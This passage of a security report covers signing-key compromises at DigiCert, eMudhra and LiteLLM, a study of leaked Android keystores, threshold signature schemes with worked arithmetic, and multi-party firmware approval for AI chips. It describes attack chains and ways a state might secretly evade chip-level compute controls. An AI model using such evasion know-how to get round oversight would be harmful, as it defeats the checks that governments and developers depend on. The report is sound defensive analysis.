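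From there the attacker used a function that lets support staff see a customer's account as the customer sees it, but not place or manage orders. The function displayed the initialisation codes for certificates that DigiCert had approved but not yet delivered. Anyone with such a code and an approved order could collect the certificate. The attacker used codes from several customers' accounts to obtain Extended Validation (EV) code-signing certificates, the type that requires the most thorough identity checks.

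DigiCert had made those checks, but on the customers. Its own keys never left its control, and its systems issued the certificates in the normal way, so storing the keys more securely would not have helped.

DigiCert found the first infected machine within a day but took longer to find the second, where the security software was missing or not working. Cybersecurity Help's *DigiCert breach leads to theft of code signing certs* dates the second infection to 4 April, and SecurityWeek dates its discovery to 14 April, ten days later. Help Net Security gives the delay as "almost two weeks", which fits better if the count starts with the first infection.

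DigiCert revoked 60 certificates and tied 27 of them to the attacker. Outsiders had reported 11 of the 27 after linking them to malware, and DigiCert's investigation found the other 16. DigiCert revoked the remaining 33 because it could not confirm that the customers controlled them. Someone had used the stolen certificates to sign Zhong Stealer, a malware family linked to cryptocurrency theft.

DigiCert called itself "lucky" that a researcher had reported the misuse and kept talking to its support team, because this led it to the second machine. DigiCert's later notice, *Certificate Management 05-04-2026* (2026), described the certificates as "quickly revoked". DigiCert did revoke them all within 24 hours of discovering each problem, but by then the attacker had had enough time to sign and distribute malware.

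Botcrawl's *DigiCert Revokes 60 Code Signing Certificates After Support Malware Incident* adds that DigiCert backdated each revocation to the certificate's issue date. If DigiCert had used the date of discovery, malware signed and timestamped before then could have kept its valid signatures. Backdating also invalidates legitimate signatures, but there were probably few of these from the 27 certificates that the attacker had collected.

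At about the same time, Microsoft's Defender antivirus program mistook some of DigiCert's genuine root certificates for malware and removed them from some Windows machines. Microsoft fixed the error, which DigiCert described as unrelated to the breach.

### eMudhra: keys that anyone could compute

The eMudhra case is the closest of the five to a root compromise. eMudhra is an Indian certificate authority whose roots the main browsers and operating systems trusted. On 30 April 2025 it generated keys for 24 intermediate certificates in a key ceremony, a scripted and recorded procedure. According to Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026), eight of the private keys were numbers smaller than 256. Six were for certifying websites and two for certifying the keys of software publishers.

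eMudhra used the elliptic curve P-384, where the private number d in Q = dG should be random and about 116 digits long. The best known attack on ordinary computers then takes about 2^192 steps. If d is below 256, an attacker can compute G, 2G, 3G and so on up to 255G and see which one equals the public point Q. OKDIARIO's *La clave secreta era el número 4* gives the eight values as 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237, citing an analysis by the internet company Cloudflare. Scott Helme, a security researcher, used his laptop to recover the keys from the public certificates in under a second.

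eMudhra blames a faulty script. The ceremony had produced a set of strong keys, but a step that encrypted and decrypted them for transfer also produced a weak set with similar labels. Staff then chose the weak ones when they prepared the certificates. iTnews' *Cloudflare warns fixing botched eMudhra certs goes beyond browsers* reports a slightly different version, in which the second set came from an approved test. OKDIARIO notes that eMudhra has not confirmed the exact cause, and that the error survived two audit cycles.

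Someone could have caught the mix-up by comparing the public key in each certificate with the one in the ceremony record, if that record contained the strong keys. In a 2025 report on Mozilla's bug tracker, eMudhra admitted that on 29 May, a month after the ceremony, it had signed the revocation lists of six new intermediates with keys that did not match them. An outsider had noticed that error too. It may have been an early warning, but nobody appears to have established that the two errors are connected.

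On 17 October 2026 a researcher who goes by Wayne found the weak keys while checking a public database of certificates. To prove it, he used all eight to sign a short message containing his name, then alerted eMudhra and the main browser and operating-system makers. Chrome published a block 100 minutes after receiving the report, and Firefox completed its own in just under three hours. eMudhra revoked the certificates the next day, Apple blocked them on 19 October, and Microsoft did so on 20 October.

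Software outside the browsers was much harder to fix. Many servers and command-line tools use the Go programming language's own certificate checker, which does not look up revocations. On 20 October the Go project released versions that reject the eight keys, citing "specific security concerns around their operation". The Hacker News' *Go Issues Emergency Update Blocking Eight CA Keys Over Undisclosed Security Concerns* (2026) points out that a program written in Go gets this protection only when its developer rebuilds it.

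Go blocks the public keys, whichever certificate they appear in. This matters because another authority, Sectigo, had also issued certificates for the eight keys, so verifiers could trace them to a Sectigo root as well as eMudhra's. iTnews found that curl, a download tool supplied with macOS, still accepted the weak keys after Apple's block because it uses its own list of roots. The suggested workaround was to delete one Sectigo root and one eMudhra root from that list.

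Mozilla removed its trust in the eMudhra root that had signed the website intermediates, and Google announced that Chrome would do the same. eMudhra estimated that about 30,000 customer certificates needed replacing, although none came from the weak keys. It left the business of issuing public website certificates on 22 October. *Eight eMudhra certificate authority keys compromised* (Singh, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the incident "does not affect eMudhra's root CA private keys". Nothing made public contradicts this, so the root key was probably safe. eMudhra still lost the use of the root because browser makers could not be sure that every verifier would learn about the bad intermediates.

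Investigators have found no proof that anyone used the keys in an attack. The public evidence comes mainly from Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs in which website certificates must usually appear for browsers to accept them. The logs contained no suspicious certificates from before the block. But an attacker could have used an unlogged forged certificate against software that does not check the logs. The researchers said in their advisory, quoted in Biometric Update's *eMudhra cryptographic failure raises questions about digital identity trust*, that they do not know whether anyone did.

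India's information technology ministry was more confident, calling the impact on Indian websites and applications "very limited and for a very short interval". Hindustan Times' *Centre orders probe as Indian firm's key-making error leaves holes* questions how the ministry could know. That doubt is justified because the keys were usable for almost 18 months and the most useful record does not cover the software most at risk.

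Cloudflare's measurements, published on 30 October, leave the question open. In one week it counted about 22,000 connection attempts involving the weak keys. Two-thirds went to sites that people had built to test for the flaw. Nearly all the others involved servers using certificates signed with the weak keys, including about 160 connections where the certificate named another organisation's domain. Cloudflare thinks a default setting on those servers caused this, not an attempt at interception. Its count began on 21 October, the day after Mozilla disclosed the keys' weakness, so it cannot show what happened earlier.

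The two code-signing keys, both of which Microsoft trusted, matter most for AI applications. Mint's *eMudhra intermediate CA certificates compromised* reports a warning from CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, that attackers could use the compromised keys to make malicious software appear to come from a trusted publisher. They could have impersonated any publisher, including an AI developer with no connection to eMudhra. A forged code-signing certificate would not normally appear in Certificate Transparency logs, which cover website certificates.

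### LiteLLM: a malicious release from the real pipeline

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway, a program that passes an application's requests to whichever language model the user has chosen. On 27 May 2026 one of its developers accidentally published a configuration file in a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to a system that LiteLLM used to run AI agents. This master key was an access credential, not a signing key.

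The team noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed credentials for revocation, but never revoked the master key. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes what followed, based on LiteLLM's own account.

1. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the master key to enter the agent system. There they found a GitHub token that agents used to propose code changes. It belonged to the account of the organisation's owner and had no restrictions, so it gave the attacker control of every repository.
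2. That evening the attacker ran workflows in temporary branches to steal the tokens of two engineers, and deleted the records of the runs minutes later.
3. On the morning of 21 October the attacker overrode the branch protection rules and pointed the release pipeline at a lookalike repository, Berri-AI/litellm instead of BerriAI/litellm.
4. The pipeline published the malicious version 1.107.0 on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, at about 11:40 UTC, followed by container images six minutes later. The package stole credentials and installed a backdoor.
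5. The attacker deleted more run records at 11:53. At 12:06 a researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack. PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23, and LiteLLM finished removing or replacing the images at 14:20.

The release had also passed an approval rule. Normally one engineer started a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, approved it. Earlier that week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to publish fixes more often, letting any engineer approve a release that another had started. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with the other. No genuine approver was involved, whereas in the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, attackers deceived real approvers.

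The old rule would have made the attack harder, since the attacker would also have needed the office device. It might not have prevented the attack, because someone with an owner's access, who had already overridden the branch protection, might have been able to change the approval rule too.

### Android keys in public repositories

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched public GitHub repositories for Android signing keys every month from April 2023 to August 2024. Their paper, *A Longitudinal Study of Android Apps Signing Key Protection*, provides the best systematic evidence of how common careless key storage is.

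Android developers usually certify their own keys. A phone accepts an update only if the same developer signed it, so the key that signs each release is also the key the phone trusts, as with the bare keys and self-signed certificates some model publishers use. Google recommends that these keys stay valid for at least 25 years. In this sense, a leaked Android key is more like a compromised root key than anything in the OpenAI or DigiCert cases, although it affects only one developer's applications.

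Meng and colleagues looked for Android projects whose build settings mentioned signing, downloaded them and extracted the keystores, which are password-protected files containing private keys. They counted a keystore as compromised only if a password in the same repository opened it, and did not try to break any passwords. Of the 56,510 keystore files they found, 46,619 (82.5%) came with a password in plain text. The most common passwords were "android", "password" and "123456".

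Many of these files were copies. Without duplicates, there were 5,673 compromised keystores containing 6,602 signing keys. The study sometimes mistakenly gives 5,673 as the number of keys.

Meng and colleagues compared the compromised certificates with those of 4,196 applications to find out which keys had signed real applications. About a thousand were popular free applications from Google Play's list, another thousand came from a Chinese store's list, and the rest were preinstalled on 11 devices. Twenty-six of the compromised certificates matched 278 applications, 26 from app stores and 252 preinstalled. The owners of the leaked keys included Baidu, Xiaomi and the travel company Ctrip.

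Of the 13 compromised keys that had signed the preinstalled applications, the study classifies 12 as test keys, which Google publishes with Android's source code and tells manufacturers never to use in products. Manufacturers used them anyway, so most of these applications don't show that a manufacturer lost a secret. One of the 12 also appears elsewhere in the study as Xiaomi's own key, so the division between test keys and manufacturers' keys isn't exact. Anyone can sign with a published key pair, so using one is still dangerous, but the remedy is to stop using the test keys rather than to store private keys more carefully.

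The estimate that the leaks affect "over 10 billion users" is based on download counts, which include repeat installations and several devices per person. It can't be a count of people, because the world has fewer than 10 billion. The number of confirmed matches is more useful.

Meng and colleagues also showed that an attack could work. They added code that recorded keystrokes to Baidu's keyboard application, gave it a higher version number and signed it with the leaked key. Their test phone installed it as an update to the real application. An attacker would still have to get the false update to the user. Google Play has further protections, so the risk is greatest for applications that come from other stores or are preinstalled by manufacturers.

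The study shows that keys were exposed and that attacks were possible, but it did not examine whether criminals had used the keys. It probably underestimates exposure among popular applications, because it left out private repositories, keys stolen by other means, and keystores whose passwords were not in the same repository. Most of the 5,673 keystores matched nothing in the sample, and many may belong to exercises or abandoned projects. The total is therefore weak evidence of how often professional developers lose a key, and even weaker evidence of how often AI laboratories do.

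### What practitioners report

Interviews can reveal practices that public repositories don't record. For *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024), Kalu, Singla and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners from 13 organisations. They asked where each team used signing, what made it difficult, how much it mattered and whether outside events had changed the team's practices.

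The practitioners described technical, organisational and human obstacles to signing, and disagreed about how important it was. Adoption seemed to have changed little in response to new standards or to major attacks such as the one on SolarWinds, in which intruders inserted malicious code into a widely used network-management product. This gives little reason to expect the incidents of 2026 to improve key management on their own. OpenAI did speed up its protections after the Axios incident, but it had been directly affected.

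The participants were not a representative sample. Six came from an industry conference's organising committee, on which one of the researchers served, seven were other contacts, and five came through recommendations. All worked either for companies with security products or in their company's security team. Kalu and colleagues accepted this bias to reach senior people who are hard to recruit. Their results can show the kinds of problems that arise, but not how many companies have them. None of their four research questions concerned how often organisations lose keys, and people may hesitate to describe their own employer's failures even anonymously.

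### Cases that stay hidden

Outsiders helped uncover three of the five incidents, each time from public evidence. Wayne could find eMudhra's weak keys because the flaw was visible in its certificates. Researchers noticed DigiCert's problem because someone was distributing signed malware. The malicious LiteLLM release was on a public registry, where someone reported it after 26 minutes. A thief who copied a strong key and used it once, against one target, would leave none of these clues.

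A compromise becomes public if someone detects it and the owner then discloses it. For example, if half of all compromises were detected and owners disclosed half of those, three-quarters would stay hidden from the public. The hidden cases will also tend to differ from the public ones, because careful attackers are the least likely to be detected and companies with no duty to report are probably the least likely to disclose. Certificate authorities have to explain serious failures to the browser makers that trust them, while an AI developer that loses its own release key may have no comparable obligation.

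In 2025 members of the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, described theft of code-signing certificates as relatively rare. Criminals who run large campaigns often need new certificates and mostly get them by setting up shell companies, such as a small pizza shop with an EV code-signing certificate. Stolen certificates were generally linked to well-resourced attackers who could break into companies. This fits the documented cases. However, security companies learn most about large campaigns because they find so many samples from them, so the members' impression is weaker evidence about attacks on a single target.

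Counting announcements can also make an open company's record look worse than it is. OpenAI reported two exposures and may have lost no signing key in either, while a less careful company might have replaced its certificates without explanation or not replaced them at all.

Misuse of root keys is even harder to count, because an attacker needs only one signature from a key that its owner rarely uses.

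## Requiring several people to authorise a signature

An m-of-n rule allows a signature only when at least m of n named people approve it. Under a 3-of-5 rule, any three of the five are enough. An attacker who controls two of them can't get a signature, and the organisation can still sign if two become unavailable. One person in charge of one key is the 1-of-1 case.

People use the term for four arrangements that protect a key in very different ways.

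| Arrangement | Where the whole private key exists | What enforces the rule | Does the signature show who approved? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval rule in workflow software | In the signing system, all the time | The software, and whoever administers it | No |
| Key split into shares and reassembled | In one machine, during each signing | Arithmetic until the key is reassembled, then whoever controls that machine | No |
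| Separate signatures | There is no single key; each person has their own | The verifier, which counts valid signatures | Yes |
| Threshold signature | Nowhere during signing, though possibly in one machine when the shares are made | Arithmetic | No |

### Approval rules and separate signatures

With an approval rule, someone submits a file and the workflow software notifies the approvers. Once m of them have agreed, the software triggers the signing system to sign with an ordinary key. Because only the software enforces the m-person requirement, anyone who copies the key or can change the software's settings can sign alone. LiteLLM's release rule worked this way. Some HSMs enforce a quorum inside the device, which makes the rule harder to change, but the device still holds the whole key.

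Approval rules are cheap and quick, and the software can log who approved what. They are a reasonable choice for a release key in daily use but weak as the only protection for a root key.

With separate signatures, each approver signs the release with their own key, and the publisher attaches all the signatures. The verifier already has the n public keys and the number m, and it accepts the release if it finds valid signatures from at least m different keys. The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates, protects its root this way.

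An attacker now needs m private keys, and breaking into the publisher's systems doesn't get around this because the user's machine counts the signatures. The method also works with any signature algorithm, including those that resist quantum computers. Its main drawback is that every verifier needs the list of approvers and a way to count their signatures, so replacing an approver means updating the list that verifiers trust. Ordinary certificates don't support multiple approvers, since each has room for only one issuer's signature.

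### Splitting a key into shares

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present, and solves it with arithmetic instead of padlocks. Padlocks would require a separate lock for each of the 462 possible groups of five, one that nobody in the group could open, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

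It takes three points to determine a parabola, because infinitely many parabolas pass through any two. To split a secret 3-of-5, a dealer (the person or program that makes the shares) hides the secret in a random parabola and gives each holder one point on it.

Suppose the secret is 11, and all arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The dealer picks two random numbers, say 4 and 7, and writes

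q(x) = 11 + 4x + 7x²

The secret is q(0), and the five shares are q(1) = 5, q(2) = 13, q(3) = 1, q(4) = 3 and q(5) = 2. The holders of shares 1, 2 and 3 can recover the secret with a formula that comes from fitting a parabola through their three points:

q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3) = 15 − 39 + 1 = −23

Modulo 17, −23 is the same as 11. Any other three holders use different multipliers and get the same answer.

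Two holders together learn nothing about the secret. The holders of shares 1 and 2 know the values 5 and 13, but the third share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each possibility leads to a different secret. A third share of 0 would give 10, a share of 1 would give 11, and so on, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely. Real systems replace 17 with a prime number that has dozens of digits, but the argument is the same. It doesn't depend on how much computing power the attacker has, so even an attacker with a quantum computer would learn nothing from two shares, though they could still attack the public key.

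Shamir's example is a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive has a magnetic card with one share of the signing key. A signing device reads any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and then destroys the key. Shamir points out that the company doesn't have to protect the device against inspection, because it holds no secret between signings.

The device that reassembles the key needs protection against tampering. Someone who altered it beforehand could make it keep a copy of the key, and then sign without the cards that hold the key's parts. Splitting and reassembling a key therefore protects it well in storage but poorly in use. This method suits a root key used every few years, in a key ceremony on an offline machine, much better than a key that signs releases every day.

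### Signing without assembling the key

A threshold signature lets several people sign together without reassembling the key. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to do this. The specification, RFC 9591, represents the consensus of an internet research group and is not a formal standard.

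FROST works with Schnorr signatures, a family that includes Ed25519. Part of a Schnorr signature is a number

z = r + c × s

where s is the private key, r is a random number used only once, and c is a hash that depends on the message. Shamir's formula expresses s as a weighted sum of shares. That makes z a sum too, and each signer can compute one part of it without seeing anyone else's share.

In the example above, the key is 11, and signers 1, 2 and 3 take part with weights 3, −3 and 1. Suppose c is 2 and the signers choose the random numbers 6, 9 and 4.

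| Signer | Share | Weight × share × c, modulo 17 | Random number | Signer's part of z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 13 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 13 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The parts add up to 24, which is 7 modulo 17. One person with the whole key, 11, and the random number 19 (the sum of 6, 9 and 4) would compute 19 + 2 × 11 = 41, which is also 7 modulo 17. The three signers got the right answer although none of them had the whole key, and whoever added up the parts could not work out the shares because each part included a random number.

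The full protocol adds a Coordinator, which passes messages between the signers and needs no secrets of its own.

1. Each signer generates two one-time random numbers and sends the Coordinator public values derived from them, called commitments.
2. The Coordinator sends every signer the message and the complete list of commitments.
3. Each signer checks both, computes a part of the signature and deletes the random numbers.
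4. The Coordinator adds the parts together, checks the result against the group's public key and publishes it.

Each signer uses two random numbers because some earlier Schnorr threshold designs were open to forgery. In FROST, a hash of the message, the public key and all the commitments determines how the two numbers combine, so a part made for one message and one set of signers is useless for another. Reusing the random numbers can allow other participants to recover the entire key.

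An attacker who controls the Coordinator and m − 1 signers still can't forge a signature. But the Coordinator chooses the message, and a signer who doesn't check it will help sign whatever the Coordinator sends. Connolly and colleagues therefore recommend that signers validate what they receive.

Software that can already check Ed25519 signatures will accept those made with FROST, so the owner of an Ed25519 key can introduce multi-person signing without changing anything on users' machines. But many certificate authorities use RSA or ECDSA signatures, which FROST does not produce, though other threshold protocols do. FROST also offers no protection against quantum computers.

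The finished signature doesn't show which signers took part, so an organisation that wants to know who approved a release has to keep its own record.

The claim that nobody ever holds the key also depends on how the shares were created, which Connolly and colleagues leave outside the protocol. In the simple method, a trusted dealer generates the key, splits it and is supposed to delete it. A dealer who keeps a copy can sign alone for as long as verifiers trust the key. In the alternative, distributed key generation, each participant picks a random number and splits it among all the others. Everyone adds up the pieces they received, and the total is their share of a key equal to the sum of all the random numbers, which nobody ever computes. This is clearly better for a new root key, although the software is more complicated. NIST (2019) noted that threshold schemes create new difficulties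 in standardising and validating implementations, and an error in such software could expose the key.

### The chance that an attacker controls enough people

Suppose an attacker has a probability p of gaining control of any one person's share or approval during a year, independently of the others. The chance of controlling at least m of n people is

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over k from m to n

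where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. There is little public data on how often attackers succeed against individual signers, so the rates used here are purely illustrative.

For a 3-of-5 rule with p = 5%:

- exactly three people: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.1128%
- exactly four people: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 = 0.0030%
- all five people: 0.05⁵ = 0.00003%

The total is about 0.12% a year, roughly a fortieth of the 5% risk with a single key holder.

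This result depends heavily on the five people being compromised independently. If there is also a 1% yearly chance of an event that compromises all five together, such as a flaw in a device they all use, the total becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012, or about 1.1%. The shared cause accounts for about nine-tenths of that risk, so adding signers hardly helps. Moving to 4-of-7 cuts the independent part from 0.12% to 0.02%, but the total falls only from 1.11% to 1.02%.

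### Time and share refresh

Root keys last for years, and a stolen share still works in later years. If each share has a 5% chance of being stolen each year, the chance that an attacker has obtained a particular share within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Putting 40% into the formula gives a 32% chance that the attacker has at least three of the five shares.

That is not much better than the 40% risk of trusting one person for ten years. The two risks are equal after about thirteen and a half years, when each share has a 50% chance of having been stolen. After that the 3-of-5 rule is riskier, and at twenty years its risk is 75%, compared with 64% for the single holder. This is a problem for an organisation that splits its root key once and then leaves the shares in storage.

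Proactive share refresh solves most of the problem. Shamir noticed in 1979 that a dealer can issue new shares of the same secret by choosing a new polynomial with the same constant term. In the example, the dealer could add 3x + 5x² to the original parabola. This adds nothing at x = 0, so the secret is still 11, but all the shares change.

| Holder | Old share | Amount added, modulo 17 | New share |
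| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| 2 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The new shares of holders 1, 2 and 3 give 3 × 13 − 3 × 5 + 4 = 28, which is 11 modulo 17. An attacker who stole the old shares of holders 1 and 2 and later steals the new share of holder 3 gets 15 − 39 + 4 = −20, which is 14 modulo 17 instead of 11. The attacker has to collect three shares from the same period.

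Holders can also refresh their shares without a dealer. Each holder generates a random polynomial that equals zero at x = 0 and sends every holder the polynomial's value at that holder's position. Each holder then adds the values they received to their old share. Nobody reassembles the key, and the public key stays the same, so verifiers don't need an update.

If the holders refresh their shares every year, the attacker has to succeed within a single year. The ten-year risk is 1 − (1 − 0.00116)¹⁰, or about 1.2% instead of 32%. This assumes that the holders destroy their old shares, including any backups, and that the attacker loses access at each refresh. Malware that stays on a holder's machine will collect the new share.

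Refresh does not protect against an event that compromises all the holders at once. Including the 1% risk from a shared cause, the ten-year risk is about 11% even with yearly refresh. Refresh also can't help if someone has already copied the whole key from a dishonest dealer or a machine that reassembled it.

Refresh applies only to shares of a single key. Where verifiers count separate signatures, the equivalent is to replace the approvers' keys, which requires updating every verifier with the new public keys.

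### Are the signers really independent?

If a laboratory picks five of its own engineers to authorise signatures, they probably share an employer, a login system and a model of laptop. An administrator who can reset their passwords may be able to act as all five. In the LiteLLM attack, the two approvals were nominally independent, but both came from one stolen token.

Each thing that signers have in common gives an attacker a different way to reach several of them:

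- A shared employer can instruct or pressure its staff, and one intruder in its network may reach all of them.
- A shared device model can have a flaw that exposes every share stored on it. The same is true of the software that generated the keys, as in the eMudhra case.
- A shared jurisdiction lets one court or security agency compel several signers, possibly while forbidding them to tell anyone.

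Signers can also be fooled together if they all rely on the same screen to see what they are approving.

A useful test is to group the signers by each of these in turn. No group should contain m or more people, because a single failure could then provide enough approvals to sign, or more than n − m, because losing the group would leave too few signers. For a 3-of-5 rule both limits are two, so the signers need at least three device models and three jurisdictions.

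Suppose the five signers fall into groups of two, two and one, and each group has its own 1% yearly risk of a shared failure on top of the 5% individual risks. The chance that an attacker controls three signers is then about 0.44%, compared with 1.1% when a single shared failure can compromise all five. Separating the signers therefore cuts the risk by more than half, but not to the 0.12% that would result from individual risks alone.

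Applying the same test to employers would limit the laboratory to two of the five signers, and the other three could then sign without it. Most laboratories would not accept that. One alternative is to require approval from two of three employees and one of two outsiders. A developer can build this rule into the key by splitting it as s = a + b, then sharing a among the employees and b among the outsiders, so that neither group can sign alone.

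With the same 5% individual risks and a 1% risk of a failure that affects all the employees, an attacker has about a 0.17% chance a year of compromising enough people in both groups to sign. This is lower than the risk for plain 3-of-5 with one employer, provided that nothing links the outsiders to the employees or to each other. However, the laboratory can't sign if both outsiders refuse or are unavailable.

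### Lost shares, absent signers and urgent fixes

The owner has to obtain as many approvals as an attacker does. With a 3-of-5 scheme, the owner can lose two shares and still sign. Losing a third makes the key unrecoverable unless there is a backup, and a lost root key has to be replaced in every verifier.

Losses build up over time, as thefts do. If each holder has a 2% chance a year of losing their share, through a dead device or a forgotten password, the chance of losing at least three of five over ten years is about 4.6%. If the owner checks every year and replaces missing shares, the chance falls below 0.1%. Shamir showed that new shares can be added without changing the existing ones, as long as enough holders remain. A yearly refresh is a good time to replace lost shares, because a holder who can't take part has probably lost theirs.

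An employee's share of the signing key keeps working after they leave, and the organisation can't prove that they have deleted it. Refreshing the remaining shares makes the old one useless.

Temporary absences are a more frequent problem. In FROST, a signing attempt fails if any chosen signer goes silent or sends a malformed part. The Coordinator can identify who sent a bad part, replace them and start again. Silence is harder to handle because, within the protocol, a refusal looks the same as a flat battery, so the application has to set a limit on how long to wait. Connolly and colleagues mention ROAST, an additional protocol that keeps FROST signing going when some participants don't cooperate.

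Urgent security fixes are the hardest case for multi-person authorisation, because waiting for signers leaves users exposed. An emergency procedure that lets one person sign is a 1-of-n rule, so an attacker who compromises any one signer can use it too.

An organisation can save time by setting a strict threshold for the root key and a lower one for release keys, which sign the fixes. It can also set a lower threshold for actions that only remove authority, such as revoking a key. One dishonest person with that power could disrupt releases but not publish a false one.

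### Choosing m and n

Shamir suggested n = 2m − 1, which gives 2-of-3, 3-of-5 and 4-of-7. With 3-of-5, the owner can still sign after losing two shares, and an attacker who copies two of the remaining three can't. The formula protects equally against theft and loss, which is a sensible starting point when the owner has no strong reason to fear one more than the other.

The table compares several rules, again with illustrative figures. Each person has a 5% chance a year of being compromised and a 10% chance of being unavailable when a signature is needed.

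| Rule | Yearly risk of a false signature, independent signers | Same risk with a 1% shared cause | Chance that too few signers are available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1-of-1 | 5% | 6% | 10% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 0.05% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 8.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 41% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.02% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Requiring all five people to sign looks almost unbreakable if they are independent, but about two in five signing attempts would fail. If a shared cause can compromise several signers at once, 4-of-5 and 5-of-5 are barely safer than 3-of-5 and much less convenient. Making the signers more different from each other would probably help more than raising the number required.

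The availability column is optimistic because absences also have shared causes, such as a public holiday or an outage in the company's login system. Attackers may choose those moments to attack.

The right balance depends on the key. A false signature from a root key can affect every user, while a day's delay in using it usually affects nobody, so a root key justifies a higher m than a release key. It also justifies a higher n, because losing it permanently would do so much damage. But having more holders means vetting, training and keeping in contact with more people, and makes it harder to find holders with nothing important in common.

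Shamir also described giving people different numbers of shares. With a threshold of three, a company's president could hold three shares, each vice-president two and each other executive one, so the president could sign alone. This is convenient for cheques, but for a root key it would bring back the single point of failure that the threshold is meant to remove.

### Approval divided among rivals

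Rivals are more independent signatories than colleagues, but they are harder to reach. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), for example, describes a small processor that would monitor an AI chip's activity and could enforce agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. Governments that don't trust each other might rely on it to check compliance with a treaty. The rules would need updating, and no single government should be able to rewrite them.

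Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that a chip should accept new firmware, its built-in software, only if k of n parties have signed it (k has the same meaning as m). Their example code follows the separate-signature arrangement, with the chip as the verifier:

1. The chip computes the hash of the new firmware.
2. It takes each signature in turn and ignores any from a party that is not on its list.
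3. It ignores further signatures from a party that it has already counted. Without this step, one party could submit k signatures and pass alone.
4. It checks the signature with that party's public key and, if it is valid, adds the party to the count.
5. It accepts the firmware as soon as the count reaches k.

Different updates could need different thresholds. Replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, while changing a setting within a fixed range might take fewer signatures.

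An update could also change the list of parties or the value of k. This flexibility is useful, but unless some part of the rule is impossible to change, any k parties acting together could permanently remove the others or abolish the threshold that protects a minority.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion report, warns that a majority of states could use this power to pass rules that slow down a type of chip used mainly by one rival. A major state would therefore want enough votes to block changes. The report puts that number at n − k, which is one too few. Under a 3-of-5 rule, two refusals still leave three parties to sign, so blocking takes three votes, or n − k + 1 in general.

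Its basic design avoids the problem by limiting the approvers to a small group of major states or blocs and requiring all of them to sign new rules. This protects each approver from the others, but it slows agreement and lets the approver least worried about a risk decide whether the rules address it.

A veto becomes more dangerous when approvals expire. Each update would last for a limited time, perhaps three months, so that nobody could keep running old rules. If the approvers failed to agree on a replacement, every chip could lock down. A state that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's. The companion report therefore allows a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, to extend the current update.

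If too few approvals are required, one state could also publicly sign stricter rules while secretly signing an extension of the old ones, which it would keep using in its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that newer rules existed. One suggested remedy is to keep each approver's private key in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting updates, although the companion report leaves the details to further research.

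Nobody appears to have tried this approval process. In theory, signers from rival states would be largely independent, since they have different employers and jurisdictions and strong reasons not to help each other cheat. But they would all be approving the same firmware, so if none of their experts noticed a flaw, the flawed firmware would still receive all the required signatures.

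## How multi-person approval is run, and what approvers can check

An m-of-n rule sets how many people must approve a signature. The organisation also has to bring those people, the signing device and the right file together without giving anyone a chance to act alone. For a root key, it usually does this in a key ceremony, where participants follow a written script in front of witnesses and cameras.

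### The DNS root key ceremony

The ceremony with the fullest public record protects the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns names such as example.com into network addresses. DNSSEC, a set of extensions to DNS, adds signatures that let software check where an answer came from and whether anyone changed it. Every chain of signatures starts from the root key, called the key signing key (KSK). The KSK signs only the root's own set of keys, including the one Verisign uses to sign the root directory. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the internet body ICANN, holds the KSK, which does the same job as a software publisher's root key.

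PTI keeps the KSK in HSMs at two sites, one in California and one in Virginia. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, it usually holds four ceremonies a year, each of which signs the keys for three months. (IANA is the name of the set of functions that PTI performs.) IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides the work among these roles:

| Role | People per site | What they control |
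| --- | --- | --- |
| Ceremony administrator | At least 2 | Runs the ceremony and holds the guard key, which every safe deposit box needs |
| Internal witness | At least 2 | Accompanies the administrator and attests that everyone followed the script |
| Controller of the equipment safe | 2 | The combination of the safe that contains the HSMs |
| Controller of the credentials safe | 2 | The combination of the safe that contains the deposit boxes |
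| Crypto officer | 7 | The other key to one deposit box, which contains a smartcard for activating the HSM |
| Recovery key share holder | 7 for both sites together | One share of the key that encrypts the backups |
| System administrator | At least 2 | Repairs equipment that fails |

The crypto officers and recovery key share holders come from the internet's technical community and must have no affiliation with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. No contract obliges them to attend. Since nobody may hold two roles and a crypto officer may serve only one site, PTI needs at least 35 people to look after this key.

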